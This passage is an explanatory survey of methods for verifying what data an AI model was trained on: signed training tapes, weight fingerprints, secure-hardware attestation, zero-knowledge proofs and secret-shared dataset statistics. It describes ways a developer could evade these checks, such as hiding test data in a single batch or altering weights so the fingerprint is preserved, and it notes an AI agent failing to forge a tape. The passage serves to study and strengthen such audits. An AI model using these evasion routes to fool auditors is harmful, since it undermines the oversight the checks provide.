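The chance of catching at least one false update is 63% if there are 100 of them and 95% if there are 300. In experiments, the system caught nearly all attacks that added the amount of text earlier research had found necessary to plant a harmful behaviour. But Liu and Sharma spread the added text evenly over the training run. A reading test of 100,000 tokens could fit into a single large batch, and a developer who hid it there would escape detection 99% of the time, though seeing the questions once might not raise the model's score much.

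Recording billions of weights at every update would be too slow, so the system multiplies each table of weights by a fixed random matrix and hashes the much smaller result. Changing only a few weights in a row always changes this fingerprint. To preserve it, a cheat must change many weights in the same row, which makes the change easier to find by checking weights at random.

The mathematical guarantee is still weak in the worst case, because each check directly compares only one randomly chosen weight. Someone who altered a single row in just the right way would probably pass the check. Liu and Sharma tried to exploit this weakness by changing the behavior of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint. Fingerprint checks detected every altered model they report.

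### What can a verifier check without the training data?

The tape also has hashes for every fixed-length run of consecutive tokens in a batch. The researchers' sample code uses runs of 32 tokens. Anyone with a passage at least that long can compute the same hashes and look for them on the tape.

If the developer releases the training data as well as the model, the verifier can hash the whole corpus and compare it with the tape. This reveals both text that the developer added without declaring it and text that the developer declared but left out. Liu and Sharma call these inclusion and exclusion attacks, although their written definition of exclusion attacks is confusing.

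A verifier who has only the model's weights and the test questions can still detect undeclared test data by hashing the questions and looking for them on the tape. She cannot tell whether anything is missing from the tape, because she has no corpus to compare it with.

The newspaper team would be in this second position, because it can release its models but not the articles. Ben, who has no licence, could check whether the team had trained on exact copies of the test questions, but not whether it had used all 5 billion tokens of news. He would also miss reworded questions, as he would with a published membership filter.

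A licensed corpus poses another problem, because the hashes may give away the text. For tokens t₁ to t₃₂, represented as numbers, the hash is:

h₁ = t₁a³¹ + t₂a³⁰ + … + t₃₂ (mod p)

Here a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. The next hash, h₂, covers t₂ to t₃₃. If an outsider multiplies h₁ by a and subtracts the result from h₂, almost everything cancels:

h₂ − a·h₁ = t₃₃ − t₁a³² (mod p)

Only two unknown tokens remain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible pairs, and if p is large enough, usually only one fits. Anyone who has the hashes in order and knows a and p could therefore recover the articles. The newspaper team would have to let only an auditor see the tape or hash the text more safely.

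### What does Training Witnesses cost, and whom must the verifier trust?

The largest test used a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two graphics chips. Recording and checking the run made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. The trained model was bit-for-bit identical with and without the system on the same hardware.

The checks run on the developer's own computers, so the verifier has to trust that the developer has not tampered with the program that signs the tape. Liu and Sharma deliberately made the program hard to read and alter. They asked an AI agent to forge a tape, and it failed after eight hours of work. They do not claim the program is fully secure, and nobody has professionally audited its security. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could remove the need to trust the developer on this point, but it would be slower.

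### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip can then sign a statement that gives a hash of the program and its results. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's key and learns which program produced the results.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) used attestation to link a description of a dataset to a model. One protected program reads the training data, calculates a statistic such as the share of women in it, and signs the statistic together with a hash of the data. A second program trains the model and signs the hashes of the data and the finished model. If the data hashes in the two signed statements match, the statistic describes the data that produced the model.

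The newspaper team could use the same method to attest that 5% of its tokens carried the label "licensed news". But the *Laminator* experiments ran on an Intel processor, and their largest model had only 14.7 million parameters. Large language models need graphics chips, which until recently had no protected mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) avoids the need for a protected graphics chip by doing the heavy computation on an ordinary one and repeating a random part of it inside a protected processor.

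Newer graphics chips have a protected mode of their own. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared training with the protection on and off, on eight chips in one machine. With it on, each training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for one with about 43 billion. When they trained the first model with less precise numbers, which normally saves time, the protection made each step 24% longer. Almost all the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between chips.

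These figures come from employees of Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. They measured only speed, and did not measure the overhead of attestation or test whether the protection could withstand an attack. Large training runs also use many machines, and the protected mode blocks the fast direct transfers normally used between them, so the slowdown could be greater. No experiment in these papers included attestation of a large language model's training data.

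The verifier also has to trust a small number of chip makers. A journal checking a paper may accept this, but rival governments might reject it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For example, a developer could prove that training on the corpus behind a published root produced a particular model, without revealing the corpus or the weights.

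The developer rewrites the training calculation as equations in whole numbers. It then commits to the data, the weights and every intermediate result. The verifier asks random questions about the equations, and the developer answers in a way that reveals nothing else about the values. If any equation is false, at least one answer will almost certainly be wrong. In practice, a program usually derives the questions from hashes, so the developer can publish a proof that anyone can check.

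Much of a language model's computation is adding up long lists of products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so about a million terms take 20 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a table agreed in advance.

Such a proof is fast to check but very slow to produce, because the developer has to account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model requires about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, which the program has to use in stages.

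The models whose training can be proved have grown quickly. In 2023, researchers could prove that they had trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, as claimed. *zkDL* (2023) extended the method to neural networks with about 10 million parameters. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image model.

The largest example that Xia and colleagues list is VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. This fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights. Proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps on one chip would take 141 to 288 days. Proving pretraining would be slower still, because every step changes all the weights.

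These proofs hide the data but not the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the verifier needs to know which calculation the developer is proving. This would be no problem for the newspaper team, which publishes its code anyway, but a company that withholds its data to protect its training method might refuse to disclose that method.

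### Are there cheaper zero-knowledge proofs?

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves time by having the developer prove only how well a finished model performs, not how they trained it. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the text. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights.

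Proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens of text took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Dora could use this method to test a private model on new reading questions. The result would help her judge whether the three-point gain was real, but she could not learn from it whether any newspaper was in the corpus.

Another option is to prove only a random selection of training steps. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose this for the largest models. Before training, the developer would publish hashes that fix the dataset, the starting weights and the model's design. During training, it would commit to intermediate results, while a device controlled by the auditor recorded traffic between the machines. The auditor could later pick steps at random and demand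 a proof for each.

The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of the added cost would come from making the calculations exactly repeatable. The estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs. Nobody has built the system yet, and the researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years. They list 13 problems to solve first.

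### Can a developer prove its composition table?

Verifying a statistic about the training data, such as "licensed news, 5%", requires much less computation than verifying a whole training run. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with statistics such as the share of women in a dataset.

The cryptographic method splits every value into two random-looking shares and sends each share to a different server. Suppose a corpus has three documents, each labeled 1 if it is news and 0 if it is not. All the arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits.

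| Document | Label | Share sent to server 1 | Share sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Recipe | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Newspaper article | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total, last two digits | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Neither server can learn any label from its own shares. But when the verifier adds the two totals, she gets 102. Keeping only the last two digits gives 2, the correct number of news articles. To measure the fraction of tokens, the team could split each document's token count in the same way.

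The servers then train the model on the same shares, which prevents the team from passing the check with one dataset and training on another. Checking the statistic required the servers to exchange only about 0.01 GB of data. Training took 18 to 35 minutes and required up to 1,438 GB, even though the models were tiny. The method also fails if the two servers secretly combine their shares.

The researchers also tried to estimate the statistic from the finished model. They trained 1,000 models on datasets with known shares, then trained a classifier to recognise differences in the models' weights. The classifier worked perfectly when a census dataset contained no women or only women. But when the true share was near 50%, a threshold that accepted 5% of false claims accepted only 13% of true ones. They therefore suggest using the estimate first and the cryptographic method for disputed cases.

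Auditors could use zero-knowledge proofs to answer similar questions. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), first proves that training on a committed dataset produced the committed weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on the data or the model, which could include the share of the data that came from each source.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to a composition table for a language model. It proves that fine-tuning respected a quota for each source, and discloses rough totals without revealing which examples the developer used. Xia and colleagues list a time of 17 to 31 seconds per step for it but no model size. A developer could already prove a table of totals for a committed corpus with fairly little computation, but proving that a large pretrained model was trained on that corpus still takes a lot.

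### What no proof settles

A proof can establish that 5% of the tokens carry the label "licensed news", but not that the label is true. If the team mislabelled a collection of blog posts, the calculation would still be correct.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method, however much time it has, can verify all calculations that depend on an outside source, such as human judgement or the web. An efficient method exists if the source signs each answer. For the newspaper study, the archive could sign every article on delivery, and the team could then prove that all its licensed news carried a valid signature.

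The signature would show that the archive supplied the article, but not that the archive had the right to sell it. Whether a licence permits training, or had expired before training began, depends on the contract and perhaps on a court's ruling. *Laminator* leaves such questions to outside certifiers, whose statements accompany those from the chip. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, researchers have not yet defined the correct use of licensed data precisely enough to verify it.

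Data can also enter a model before the record begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a developer that trains first on a private dataset and then on the declared one. A perfect record of the second stage would reveal nothing about the first. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the starting weights but make no claim about how the developer produced them. The newspaper team could avoid the problem by starting from random weights generated from a published seed. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model would also need a proof from that company.

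Synthetic text causes the same difficulty even when training starts from random weights. If Alibaba had committed to the industrial text that its Qwen models rewrote, an auditor could have confirmed that Alibaba trained on exactly that text. The auditor would still not know which documents Qwen had learned from, or whether it had reproduced passages from any of them.
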